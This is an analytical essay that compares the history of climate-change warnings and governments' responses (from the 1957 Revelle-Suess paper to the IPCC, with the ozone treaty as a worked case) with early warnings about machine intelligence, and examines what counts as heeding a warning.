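# Were the climate warnings heeded? The thirty years from the 1957 carbon dioxide paper to the IPCC, and what they imply for AI

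## The contrast between climate warnings and machine-intelligence warnings

Burning coal, oil and gas adds carbon dioxide to the air, which warms the Earth. Scientists worked out that this could happen well before the warming became obvious. One often-cited early statement is in a 1957 paper by the oceanographer Roger Revelle and the chemist Hans Suess, of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, on how much of the gas the oceans take up. In 1988 governments created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its member governments commission and approve scientific assessments, in which experts set out for decision-makers what researchers know.

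In the decades after the Second World War, a few mathematicians also wrote that machines might one day outdo people and escape their control. The first government institutes for the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) date from 2023. Writers on AI sometimes compare the two histories and conclude that governments heeded the climate scientists and ignored the people who worried about machines. That conclusion may be right, but it depends on separate claims about dates and causes, and on a view of what counts as heeding a warning. Any one of these could be wrong even if the others are right.

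### How carbon dioxide warms the Earth

Sunlight passes through the air almost unhindered and heats land and sea, which give off the heat as infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared strongly and sends part of it back down. Much of this happens in the lower air, but the planet's temperature depends on the thin layers higher up, from which heat escapes to space. More carbon dioxide changes the balance there even if the lower air already blocks all the infrared it can, as the historian Spencer Weart explains in the American Institute of Physics' *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026). The added gas raises the height from which heat escapes. Air at that height is colder and radiates less, so the Earth loses less heat than the Sun supplies, and it warms until the two are equal again. Warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas that adds to the warming. In *Carbon Dioxide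 and Climate* (1979), Charney, Arakawa and colleagues estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would add about 4 watts per square metre of heating and warm the surface by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C, once the oceans had warmed to match.

The amount of carbon dioxide in the air depends far more on total past emissions than on emissions in any one year. Plants and the oceans take up part of each year's addition, and the rest stays. In its appendix on carbon dioxide, *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* (President's Science Advisory Committee, 1965) compared the measured rise in the air with known fuel consumption and found that almost exactly half of the gas from fuel had remained. The oceans remove the surplus slowly. Their surface waters take up a typical molecule within a decade or so, but seawater chemistry pushes most of any extra gas back into the air, and the deep water that could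 store it takes centuries to turn over.

So the concentration keeps rising even when emissions are steady. Charney and colleagues calculated that if fuel use went on growing by 4 per cent a year, carbon dioxide would double by about 2030; growth of 2 per cent would delay the doubling by 15 to 20 years. If fuel use stayed at its 1979 level, the doubling would still come some time in the twenty-second century. A government that slows the growth of its emissions still adds more gas each year than the year before. By 2008, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Timeline (Milestones)* (2025), climate scientists were pointing out that temperatures would stay raised for millennia even if all emissions ceased at once. The same timeline gives the concentration as roughly 290 parts per million in the early nineteenth century, 315 in 1960 and well above 400 in 2024, and the world's mean temperature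 as about 13.6°C in the later nineteenth century and 15.0°C in the latest five-year average.

### The climate chronology

- **1896:** Svante Arrhenius, a Swedish scientist, calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 to 6°C; he feared nothing from it.
- **1938:** Guy Stewart Callendar, an English steam engineer, argued that carbon dioxide had risen by about a tenth in a century and was already warming the world, which he welcomed.
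- **1956:** Gilbert Plass, an American physicist, computed a warming of 3 to 4°C for a doubling and feared a serious problem for later generations, though not for several centuries.
- **1957:** Revelle and Suess (1957), in *Carbon dioxide exchange between atmosphere and ocean*, thought the increase in the air small but possibly "significant during future decades" if fuel use kept growing exponentially.
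- **1958:** Charles David Keeling, whom Revelle and Suess had hired, began precise measurements in Hawaii and Antarctica, and by 1960 he could report that carbon dioxide was rising.
- **1965:** President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers projected nearly 25 per cent more carbon dioxide by 2000 and feared climatic changes that "could be deleterious" to human beings.
- **1979:** A National Academy of Sciences group under the meteorologist Jule Charney found no reason to expect the warming to be negligible, and feared that the oceans would hide it until too late.
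- **1985:** Experts meeting at Villach in Austria agreed that some warming seemed inevitable and called on governments to consider treaties to restrict emissions.
- **1988:** The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set up the IPCC.
- **1992:** Governments meeting in Rio de Janeiro agreed the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the parent treaty of the next two agreements.
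- **1997:** The Kyoto Protocol set targets for industrialised nations to cut their emissions.
- **2015:** Under the Paris Agreement nearly all nations pledged to set their own targets and report their progress.

Six decades passed between Arrhenius's calculation and Revelle and Suess's paper, and for most of that time the few scientists who knew the calculation thought it wrong, for two plausible reasons. The first was that carbon dioxide already seemed to absorb as much infrared as it could. Around 1900 an assistant of the Swedish physicist Knut Ångström sent infrared through a tube of the gas, removed a third of the gas, and saw hardly any change in how much infrared got through. Ångström concluded that even a trace absorbs all it can, so adding more would make no difference. Water vapour also appeared to block the same wavelengths. According to the American Institute of Physics history,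 a standard American handbook of meteorology still treated the idea as abandoned in 1951. The second reason was that the sea holds some fifty times as much carbon as the air, and most experts assumed it would absorb whatever factories emitted.

Researchers refuted both objections within a few years of each other. Better instruments showed that the absorption bands of carbon dioxide consist of narrow lines with gaps between them, and that water vapour does not cover many of these lines. Plass used a digital computer to calculate how radiation moves up through the atmosphere, layer by layer, and found that extra carbon dioxide did matter. Revelle and Suess then used radioactive carbon-14 to track carbon between air and sea, and Revelle recognised that seawater's chemistry would stop the surface layer from keeping most of the surplus. Few readers grasped this at first, but in 1959 Bert Bolin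 and Erik Eriksson, two meteorologists in Sweden, explained it clearly and predicted that carbon dioxide would rise by some 25 per cent by 2000.

People who draw the contrast have a fair reason to date the climate warnings from 1957 rather than 1896. Arrhenius expected a doubling to take about three thousand years at the rate at which people then burned coal. He looked forward to the result, and UCAR, an American consortium for atmospheric research, quotes his hope that people would live "under a milder sky". Callendar thought that warming would hold off the return of the glaciers. Weart, in Physics Today's *The Discovery of the Risk of Global Warming* (1997), dates the change to the late 1950s, when scientists began to regard warming as a serious possibility and a potential danger. That date does not establish whether the 1957 paper itself presented warming as a danger.

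### The machine chronology

- **1950:** Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), published *The Human Use of Human Beings*; he feared that people would hand decisions to machines without first examining how the machines decide.
- **1951:** Alan Turing, the British mathematician and codebreaker, gave a lecture titled *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*; he expected thinking machines to outstrip human abilities quickly and eventually to take control.
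- **1960:** Wiener, writing in the journal *Science*, feared that a machine would pursue the purpose its makers had given it, too fast for them to step in, when that purpose was not what they really wanted.
- **1965:** I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion"; he feared that it might not be docile enough to control.
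- **2023:** Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes, whose work includes testing advanced AI systems.
- **2026:** The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI panel), a United Nations body with 40 members, held its first meeting in March.

The early warnings about AI on this list expressed different fears. Wiener wrote about a fault that could appear even in quite stupid machines, if they were fast and people relied on them. Turing raised the loss of control at the end of a short talk in which he mostly defended the idea that machines could think. Good was the most hopeful of the three. He opened his article by saying that human survival depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, and he raised the danger as a proviso. In this he was somewhat like Arrhenius, who foresaw a large effect and welcomed it, although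 Arrhenius attached no condition.

The lists also differ in their middle years. Between 1957 and 1988, the climate list includes a series of measurements and two reports that scientists wrote for the White House, either at its request or as its advisers. Some people appear more than once. Revelle chaired the group that wrote the 1965 carbon dioxide appendix, Keeling was a member of that group, and Bolin was a member of Charney's. The machine list includes no official body in the 58 years between Good's article and 2023. This gap seems to support the contrast, and is the strongest evidence for it.

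The length of the climate delay, though, depends heavily on which statement counts as the warning and which event counts as the response. The delay from the 1957 paper to the IPCC is 31 years. Counting from Charney's report shortens it to nine years, while counting from Arrhenius lengthens it to 92, which is longer than the 72 years between Turing's lecture and the first AI safety institutes. If the response was the report to Johnson, it came only eight years after the 1957 paper; if it was the first climate treaty between governments, it took 35.

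### The argument as premises

Written out, the usual contrast has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Climate scientists warned in 1957 that burning fossil fuels could do serious harm.
2. An institution, the IPCC, followed by 1988.
3. Warnings about intelligent machines from the same years had no institution for decades.
4. So governments heeded the climate warnings and did not heed the machine warnings.

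Premise 1 depends on whether Revelle and Suess's 1957 paper was a warning. A warning here is a public statement that a course of action may cause serious harm, made so that someone will act on it. A scientist can describe an alarming process without giving a warning in this sense. If the 1957 paper was not a warning, the climate warning came later, from someone else or in another form, and less time passed between the warning and the founding of the IPCC.

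The date in premise 2 is undisputed, but the word "followed" is ambiguous. It can mean that the IPCC came after the warning or that governments created it because of the warning, and the conclusion requires the second meaning. Governments may have had other reasons for wanting such a panel and for choosing its form. *Origin and Design* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, attributes the choice of an intergovernmental body largely to politics in the United States. Testing this premise therefore requires examining why governments founded the IPCC.

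Premise 3 holds on the dates alone, but it leaves open whether an attentive reader in, say, 1965 had any grounds for taking Revelle more seriously than Wiener, or whether the difference became clear only after the climate case had produced measurements, treaties and visible warming. How contemporaries received the machine warnings is relevant to that question, as is hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event more predictable once it has happened.

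Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also requires that founding an institution amounts to heeding the warning, an assumption that people who draw the contrast seldom state. Heeding a warning means responding to its content with action large enough to affect the danger, and a panel that reviews research may or may not lead anyone to do that. The evidence is the record of emissions since 1988, compared with what they would have been without the panel. A harsher possibility, that an institution can replace action and relieve governments of the pressure to do more, also needs testing.

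If creating the IPCC was itself a large part of heeding the climate warning, then governments have begun to heed the AI warnings in the same way, through the safety institutes of 2023 and the UN AI panel. If it was not, governments could found many more such bodies without much reducing the danger that Turing, Wiener and Good described.

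## When the climate warning was given

Whether Revelle and Suess warned anyone in 1957 depends on what counts as a warning. Here, it means telling the public about a serious harm so that someone will act. Scientists who write about a danger are often doing something else. They may be predicting what will happen, and may look forward to it, as Arrhenius did. They may be reporting a finding that they want colleagues to accept as true. Or they may be applying for funds, in which case the action they want is for someone to pay for research.

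The same statement can be both a warning and a request for money, and a scientist's motives are hard to recover decades later. It is easier to check whether the scientist named a serious harm, and whether the request would still make sense if the harm were imaginary. A scientist who asks for measurements because the rains may fail is giving a warning, even if measurements are all he wants for now, while one who would want the same measurements anyway, to learn how the oceans mix, is applying for money. The difference can come down to a few words. In April 1969, according to The Conversation (2023), Keeling said he had been asked to change the title of a lecture. In his original title he had asked, if carbon dioxide from fossil fuels was changing the environment, "what will we do about it?" The new title was limited to the question of whether carbon dioxide was changing the environment.

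### What Revelle and Suess wrote

Revelle and Suess wanted to know how fast carbon dioxide passes from the air into the sea, as the historian Spencer Weart describes in the American Institute of Physics' *Roger Revelle's Discovery* (2021). Coal and oil are so old that their radioactive carbon-14 has decayed, so burning them dilutes the carbon-14 in the air, and tree rings record the dilution. Revelle and Suess calculated that a molecule of carbon dioxide stays in the air for about ten years on average before it dissolves in the sea, and that the oceans turn over completely in several hundred years. Two other teams got much the same results, and all three agreed to publish at the same time. Revelle and Suess drew the comfortable conclusion that the oceans must have absorbed most of the carbon dioxide that people had released from fuel since the industrial revolution.

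One paragraph of their paper supports the opposite conclusion. Seawater is a buffered solution, meaning it resists changes in acidity. When carbon dioxide dissolves in it, a chain of reactions among the ions in the water drives some of the gas back out. Revelle calculated that the water therefore returns to balance with the air after absorbing only about a tenth as much gas as a simple estimate would suggest. If the carbon dioxide in the air rises by 10 per cent, the total in the surface water rises by only about 1 per cent.

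The oceans hold about fifty times as much carbon as the air. If they took up new carbon in that proportion, roughly 1 part in 51 of any addition, or 2 per cent, would stay in the air. If the chemical limit cuts their uptake to a tenth of that, they behave like a store only five times the size of the air, and about 1 part in 6, or 17 per cent, stays. Both figures assume that the whole ocean has mixed, which takes centuries. Only about the top 2 per cent of the water mixes quickly with the air, and that layer holds roughly as much carbon as the air does. Under the same chemical limit, it can remove only about 1 part in 11 of an addition, which leaves about 91 per cent in the air until deeper water comes up. Revelle told his collaborators privately that 80 per cent would stay. Ernest Anderson, from one of the other teams, was sceptical because nobody knew how much plants were taking up.

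Revelle and Suess added this result without rebuilding their paper around it. In their draft, which Weart found in the Scripps archives, the paragraph on seawater chemistry is on a different kind of paper, attached with Scotch tape. Weart writes in Physics Today that it "virtually contradicts" the thrust of the other pages. Revelle did redraw one curve to show carbon dioxide in the air rising in the future. But he assumed that industry would keep emitting the gas at the mid-1950s rate, in which case the increase would level off in a few centuries at 40 per cent or less. He had also heard Harrison Brown, a geochemist at the nearby California Institute of Technology, predict steep growth in population and industry. Before sending the paper off, he therefore added that the increase might become significant if fuel use kept growing exponentially. He did not link the curve or the remark to any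 harm.

Some colleagues took the reassuring conclusion to be the main one. In December 1957 Plass complained to Callendar that Revelle, Suess, Anderson and Anderson's partner James Arnold had attacked the carbon dioxide theory of climate "quite vigorously" at a meeting that year. The complaint appears in *a letter from Gilbert Plass to Guy Callendar* (2023), a post on the climate history website All Our Yesterdays. According to Plass, they thought carbon dioxide could not have risen enough in the twentieth century. Their objection was about the past, so they could still have expected fuel to warm the world later. But in the year of the supposed warning, the people credited with it were arguing against the scientist who had made the stronger claim.

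Specialists continued to read the paper this way for some time. In a later article on measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide, Bolin and Bischof cited Revelle and Suess for the opinion that the ocean had absorbed most of the gas, and then cited Bolin and Eriksson against that view. Modern summaries tend to give the opposite reading. Science News, for example, credits Revelle and Suess with reporting that the oceans take up less carbon dioxide than scientists had thought. This describes the added paragraph fairly well, but not the paper as a whole.

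### The experiment sentence

Later readers have found the warning in one sentence of the paper: "Human beings are now carrying out a large scale geophysical experiment". Revelle added that nothing like it could have happened in the past or be repeated in the future. According to Weart, this is the most quoted statement in the history of global warming, but Revelle did not mean it as a warning. He was somewhat concerned about long-term harm and had begun to say so in public. But "experiment" sounded benign and progressive to him, as it did to most scientists of the time, and in this paper he was pointing out a rare chance to study the Earth. The word has since become more ominous. By 1988 the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, could alarm people by describing a giant experiment "with the system of this planet itself".

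A passage that Revelle wrote nine years later, reprinted in All Our Yesterdays, supports Weart's reading. In the Saturday Review of 7 May 1966, he again described a large-scale geophysical experiment, from which scientists might learn a great deal about what determines weather and climate if they documented it well. He thought people's attitude to the change in the air "should probably contain more curiosity than apprehension", though he acknowledged that even a small warming might shift the belts of low rainfall. The remark doesn't prove what he meant in 1957, but it is striking because only a year earlier he had chaired the group that told President Johnson the changes might be harmful.

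The paper also had a practical purpose. In the abstract, Revelle and Suess said that existing data were inadequate for measuring future changes, and that scientists could collect much of what they needed during the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme planned for 1957 and 1958. Weart quotes a historian, identified in his notes as Bowen (2005), who judged that "this famous paper was basically a grant proposal". Revelle did soon obtain some of the programme's money for carbon dioxide measurements. Still, the phrase is a little unfair to a paper that consists mostly of calculations about carbon-14 and appeared in a specialist journal. Weart himself thinks Revelle probably wrote it mainly to show that the subject deserved attention.

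The 1957 paper does not meet the definition of a warning on either view. Revelle and Suess named no serious harm, and they would have wanted the measurements even if warming were sure to be harmless. Readers did not treat the paper as a warning either. Weart calls it ambiguous and convoluted, and finds that it drew little curiosity.

### What Revelle told Congress and the press

Revelle's public statements are better evidence for dating the warning to 1957 than the paper is. He had been talking about carbon dioxide in public for a year before the paper appeared, and he was bolder in front of politicians and reporters than in print.

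Early in 1956 Revelle testified to the House Appropriations Committee, which decides on spending. All Our Yesterdays' *Roger Revelle sexes up the dossier to House Committee on Appropriations* (2025) reprints part of the transcript. Revelle estimated that by 2010 people would have added some 1,700 billion tons of carbon dioxide to the air, about 70 per cent of the amount already there. "Now, nobody knows what this will do," he told the committee, but it might cause "a remarkable change in climate". He gave the pleasant example of an Arctic Ocean that might become navigable, with coasts where people might be able to live.

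In March 1956 newspapers picked up the story, and the Washington Post ran it under the headline "Fumes seen warming arctic seas". Time magazine followed on 28 May. It reported that Revelle thought burning fossil fuels might have "a violent effect on the earth's climate" in 50 years or so. According to the article, a warming of only one or two degrees might cause further warming. Warmer seas would release carbon dioxide and water vapour, both of which trap more heat, until the ice of Greenland and Antarctica melted and the sea flooded the coasts. But the magazine added that "Dr. Revelle has not reached the stage of warning against this catastrophe". He and his colleagues meant to keep watching and recording.

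Revelle went further on 1 May 1957, when he appeared before a House subcommittee that was considering money for the International Geophysical Year. *In 1957, Climate Scientist Warned Congress* (Brad Johnson, 2020) gives extracts from his testimony. He told the members that carbon dioxide could easily increase by about 20 per cent and that the lines of equal rainfall would then move north. Southern California and much of Texas, which he called "just barely livable" already, would turn into "real deserts". He also said, "Only God knows whether what I am saying is true or not."

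This testimony has most of what the paper lacks. It was public, Revelle named a cause and a serious harm, and some of his listeners had the power to act. Johnson's title shows that he considers it a warning. All Our Yesterdays is more cynical about the 1956 appearance, and holds that Revelle told congressmen stories to assure them that the large sums spent on big research programmes were well spent. The two views are compatible, since a scientist who needs money can also believe what he says. But the Geophysical Year covered far more than carbon dioxide, and Revelle would have wanted the money for it anyway. He did not ask Congress to do anything about fuel, or even to plan for drier states.

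Time's remark that Revelle had not reached the stage of warning is useful evidence of how he struck a journalist in 1956, but the words are the magazine's, and they came a year before he spoke of deserts. The hearing on 1 May is therefore the better source for the claim that he gave a warning in 1957. The warning was partial, since he named a real harm but made a request that did not depend on it.

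### Plass's plainer statement

Gilbert Plass had already made a more definite claim than Revelle, who in 1956 talked of what might happen. In early May 1953 Plass told a meeting of the American Geophysical Union that industry was discharging so much carbon dioxide that the average temperature was rising by "1.5 degrees per century". News agencies sent the story to papers as far away as Australia, and it then appeared in Newsweek and Time.

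The Conversation gives Plass's figure without a unit. Time's *Invisible Blanket*, from 25 May 1953, gives it as 1.5 degrees Fahrenheit every hundred years, or about 0.8°C. A reader who takes the figure as Celsius will think Plass was almost exactly right, because the world has warmed by about 1.4°C since the later nineteenth century.

According to Time, Plass also expected the climate to become drier. More carbon dioxide would keep cloud tops warm, which would weaken the air currents inside the clouds and reduce rain. A drier climate would be harmful, but Time presented it as physics. Neither account reports Plass asking anyone to act.

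Plass was more explicit in 1956, in an article reprinted with two commentaries in American Scientist's *Carbon Dioxide and the Climate* (2010). He wrote that there could be no doubt that carbon dioxide would become "an increasingly serious problem" as industry grew. He estimated that people would use up the known reserves of coal and oil in about 1,000 years, and that this would warm the world by at least 7°C and perhaps by more than 13°C. Removing the gas from the air, he wrote, would be extremely costly. He called for regular measurements at several places over a number of decades, citing the importance of carbon dioxide to the climate. Plass came closer to a warning than Revelle and Suess did in their paper, because he named a serious problem and made a request connected with it. But he expected the profound effects in a few centuries, and he ended by looking forward to the temperature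 record of the year 2000 as a test of his theory.

A careful reader in the 1950s also had reasons to doubt Plass. Revelle and his colleagues disputed the rise in carbon dioxide that he used to explain recent warming. In one of the commentaries, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt shows that Plass was partly lucky. Plass underestimated both how much carbon dioxide people were emitting and how much the oceans were absorbing, and the two errors roughly cancelled. His estimate of 3.6°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide falls within the modern range, but he left out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour in warmer air. Without them, modern calculations give only about 1.2°C. Lewis Kaplan later made a more accurate calculation but wrongly concluded from it that carbon dioxide could not change the climate, so a reader who trusted his work would have dismissed Plass's forecast.

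For this reason it is harsh to blame governments for doing nothing after 1953. *Western Australian newspaper carries climate and carbon dioxide article* (All Our Yesterdays, 2022) concedes this, since the world is full of possible threats and people who responded to all of them with instant alarm would never get anything done. The post says people knew enough to be concerned by the late 1960s or early 1970s.

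### Which year to count from

The delay before governments created the IPCC in 1988 can be anything from 3 years to 92, depending on the starting date.

| Start | Event | Years to 1988 | Question that the date suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1896 | Arrhenius's calculation | 92 | How old was the idea? |
| 1938 | Callendar's claim that warming had begun | 50 | How long had anyone claimed to see the effect? |
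| 1953 | Plass's statement in the world's newspapers | 35 | How long could the public have known of the idea? |
| 1957 | Revelle and Suess's paper; Revelle's "real deserts" testimony | 31 | How long had an organised research effort been under way? |
| 1965 | Report of President Johnson's science advisers | 23 | How long had one government known of possible harm from its own advisers? |
| 1979 | Charney's report | 9 | How long had an expert review supported the forecast? |
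| 1985 | Villach meeting | 3 | How long had experts been asking governments for a policy? |

The two earliest dates belong to the history of the science, because Arrhenius and Callendar both welcomed the warming and so gave governments no warning to heed. The 92-year interval shows how long a roughly correct idea can go without acceptance. The 1953 date is useful for asking what ordinary people could have known. According to The Conversation, any newspaper reader could have come across the basic idea by the end of the 1950s. Reading about it would not by itself have given them good reason to believe it.

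The year 1957 is a good starting point for a question about research, because Revelle and Suess pushed for the programme under which Keeling detected the rise in carbon dioxide that Plass and Revelle's circle had argued about. Weart writes in Physics Today that concerned scientists and official groups began to issue warnings only after Keeling's curve had started to climb. On his account, the measurements that came out of the 1957 paper made those warnings possible.

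The best starting date for judging whether a government responded to a warning is 1965, because that year's report to Johnson was public, included a possible harm, and came from the president's own advisers. One could argue for March 1963, when the Conservation Foundation organised a meeting in New York that Revelle and Keeling attended. The meeting's report, as quoted in All Our Yesterdays, predicted "that there will be problems". But the foundation was a private body, and starting in 1963 adds only two years.

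Others in the American government besides the president's advisers knew about the warning. According to the law article *Climate Change and the Clean Air Act of 1970*, scientists discussed climate change in the 1950s and 1960s with federal officials, White House staff and members of Congress, including Senator Edmund Muskie, and historians have understated how widely they did so. The public heard much less. When Americans turned their attention to pollution and litter in the late 1960s, carbon dioxide "remained far in the background", according to Weather Underground. So 23 years is a fair measure of the delay for officials in Washington, but would be a poor one for voters or for the many other governments that helped create the IPCC.

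The later dates are stronger candidates for when governments as a group were warned. By 1979 they could read an independent review that had looked for a reason to dismiss the warming and found none. The Villach meeting of 1985 is the first event in the table at which experts from several countries asked governments for a policy to limit the danger. Counting from Villach makes the response look prompt, at within three years, but ignores the earlier warnings. Governments will nearly always seem quick if the count starts from the last warning before they responded.

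The usual contrast needs only a small correction, which is to date the climate warning from the 1965 report instead of the 1957 paper. This shortens the delay before the IPCC from 31 years to 23, but the warning still comes first. The correction matters more for the comparison with machine intelligence, because the starting points on both sides have to be of the same kind. Turing's lecture and Good's article were the work of individuals whom no government had asked for advice. They are comparable to Callendar's paper or Plass's talk, which came 50 and 35 years before the IPCC, rather than to a report to a president.

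## What it means to heed a warning

By 1965 the American government's own advisers had warned it about the climate. Over the next three decades it paid for research, held hearings and joined a treaty, but people still disagree about whether it heeded the warning. Those who think it did tend to cite institutions such as the IPCC. Others think it failed to, and cite emissions, which have kept rising. Both sides can have their facts right because they are describing different kinds of response.

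### Five levels of response

Political scientists who study environmental agreements distinguish a policy's outputs, outcomes and impacts. The levels in this table follow that distinction, but add two that usually come before any policy exists.

| Level | What happens | Term in policy research |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Officials, journalists or the public notice the warning | None |
| Study | Someone organises research to find out whether it is true | None |
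| Institution | Governments create a body, a treaty or a rule to deal with the danger | Output |
| Action | People change what they do, for instance by closing a factory or switching fuel | Outcome |
| Effect | The danger shrinks, or grows less than it would have | Impact |

A response can stop at any of these levels. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, warned that asbestos dust was injuring workers, and her department published her report. Thirty years passed before the government surveyed the health of asbestos workers. The 1965 report to President Johnson was a serious study, but it led to no limit on carbon dioxide. In 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to cooperate on research but did not oblige anyone to make less of any chemical.

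Acting on a warning can also have little effect. In 1978 the United States banned most spray cans that contained chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that threaten the ozone layer. World production dipped, then grew again as manufacturers sold more CFCs for use in refrigerators, in foam and in cleaning electronic parts.

The levels need not come in order either. Many American shoppers gave up spray cans before the ban, so action came before the rule. Effect is the hardest level to establish. A danger can grow and still be smaller than it would have been, so measuring the effect requires an estimate of what would have happened without the warning.

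### The conditions for heeding

A government can reach several of these levels without heeding the warning. To heed it, the government must receive the warning, believe it, and do what it calls for because of the warning, on a scale large enough to affect the danger.

A warning meant for everybody may reach only a few people, as the 1965 report did, and it would be unfair to say the rest ignored it. British factory inspectors knew asbestos dust was dangerous decades before many of the builders and shipyard workers who breathed it in. The fair question is whether the warning reached people who had the power to act on it.

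A government can believe a warning without being certain it is right. When governments agreed to limit CFCs in September 1987, scientists were still gathering the evidence that would settle what was destroying ozone over Antarctica. The negotiators needed only to think the danger likely enough to justify the cost. The preamble to *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* mentions "precautionary measures" that some countries had already taken. Stated belief by itself is weak evidence that a government heeded a warning, since a government that says it is concerned but spends nothing acts just like one that has dismissed the warning.

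A government may also believe a warning and choose a remedy other than cutting emissions. In their report, Johnson's advisers suggested exploring ways to offset the warming, such as scattering reflective particles over large areas of ocean, but did not propose burning less fuel. If heeding a warning means following the advice that comes with it, a president could have heeded this one without reducing the use of fossil fuels.

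Revelle's 1957 testimony raises the same difficulty. He asked Congress for research money and got it, but that did not protect Texas from drought. The better test is whether the action would reduce the harm if the warning were true. Sea walls reduce the harm from flooding but not from drought, so a government that only builds sea walls has heeded part of the climate warning.

The right kind of action can still be far too small. When British officials surveyed asbestos workers, they found scarred lungs in about a quarter of those they examined. The government believed the survey and responded with the Asbestos Industry Regulations of 1931, which required factories to control the dust. But the rules protected only workers in the factories that made asbestos goods, not the much larger number of people who cut, fitted and removed those goods. Heeding is a matter of degree, because no sharp line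 separates too little action from enough. One rough measure is the share of the predicted harm that the action would prevent.

The easiest condition to overlook is that the warning must cause the action, because an action can reduce a danger by accident. In late 1973 Arab oil producers cut supplies, and within months the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. France had little oil of its own and burned a lot of it in power stations. In March 1974 its prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced a programme to build nuclear reactors quickly and make the country less dependent on imports. By 1990 reactors supplied about three-quarters of French electricity, and the country's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were about a fifth lower than in 1980.

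France would have built its nuclear reactors even if nobody had ever mentioned the greenhouse effect. The reactors greatly reduced its emissions, so falling emissions alone do not prove that a government heeded a climate warning. Mixed motives are more common and harder to judge. A government may support wind power for jobs, clean air and the climate at once. In that case, only the wind power it would not have supported without the warning counts as heeding it.

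### The ozone layer as a complete case

The response to CFCs reached every level and met every condition, though not all at once. CFCs were a commercial success because they are stable, nontoxic and nonflammable. According to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*, annual sales of spray cans that used them had reached 2.3 billion by 1968. In June 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a paper in *Nature* on where the gases end up.

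They could find nothing in the lower air that removes CFCs quickly. The gases barely dissolve in water, and the sunlight that reaches the ground does not break them up. They therefore drift upwards until, at heights of 20 to 40 kilometres, harsher ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, which has three, and leaves ordinary oxygen:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

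The chlorine monoxide then meets a free oxygen atom and releases the chlorine:

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine can then react again, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops.

Molina and Rowland also calculated how much of the gases would build up. A typical molecule lasts between 40 and 150 years. If factories keep emitting at a steady rate, the amount in the air grows until as much breaks down each year as they add, at which point the air holds 40 to 150 years' worth of production. In 1974 it held about five years' worth. The eventual amount would therefore be roughly 8 to 30 times the 1974 amount; they put it at 10 to 30 times. They also noted that because the gases take so long to rise, any damage would keep getting worse for some time after people noticed it.

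Molina and Rowland's 1974 paper on CFCs was not much more of a public warning than Revelle and Suess's paper. It mentioned possible environmental problems and called for better estimates. But in September 1974, about three months after it was published, Molina and Rowland told a meeting of the American Chemical Society, and the press, that CFCs in spray cans should be banned.

Scientific review and international agreements followed fairly quickly. The National Academy of Sciences broadly supported the finding in 1976, and governments adopted the Vienna Convention on 22 March 1985. Two months later, British scientists reported the severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica that became known as the ozone hole. The discovery came too late to explain the Convention, but it probably helped bring about the Montreal Protocol, which governments adopted on 16 September 1987.

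The Protocol required action, and its trade rules made it costly for a country to stay out. An earlier version of *Article 4*, published by the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty, required each member to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. From 1993, developing countries that had joined could not export the chemicals to non-members. Members also had to list products containing the chemicals and then stop importing them from non-members, unless they had objected to the list. A later version extends the import bans to further groups of chemicals.

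The treaty's trade rules were meant to persuade countries to join and to stop manufacturers from moving to countries that had not. In a chapter on the rules, Duncan Brack reports that negotiators later disagreed about which aim had mattered more. He also notes that the rules exempted any non-member that could show it was keeping to the limits. Every country has since ratified the treaty.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol was still too weak. It required industrialised members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. By Molina and Rowland's arithmetic, halving the 1974 rate of production would halve the eventual amount in the air, but that would still be 4 to 15 times the amount in 1974. Governments had received the warning, believed it and acted because of it, but on too small a scale. They corrected this in 1990 and 1992, when they agreed to end almost all CFC production,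 by 1996 in industrialised countries and later in developing ones.

The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly than countries phased out the substances that deplete it. In November 2026, the treaty's executive secretary told its members in Kigali that countries had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, the Ozone Secretariat reports. But the amount of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen only about a third of the way from its peak around 2000 to its level before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2022 scientific assessment that WMO cites projects that, if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific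 Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is poor evidence of recovery. The 2025 hole was small, while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes the 2026 hole's size mainly to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica. It is more useful to compare the hole with how large it would otherwise have been. In The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak. Outside the polar regions, ozone has recovered only slightly. *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* reports that ozone there was 2 per cent below its 1964–1980 average in 2017–2020 and had been rising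 by about 0.3 per cent a decade.

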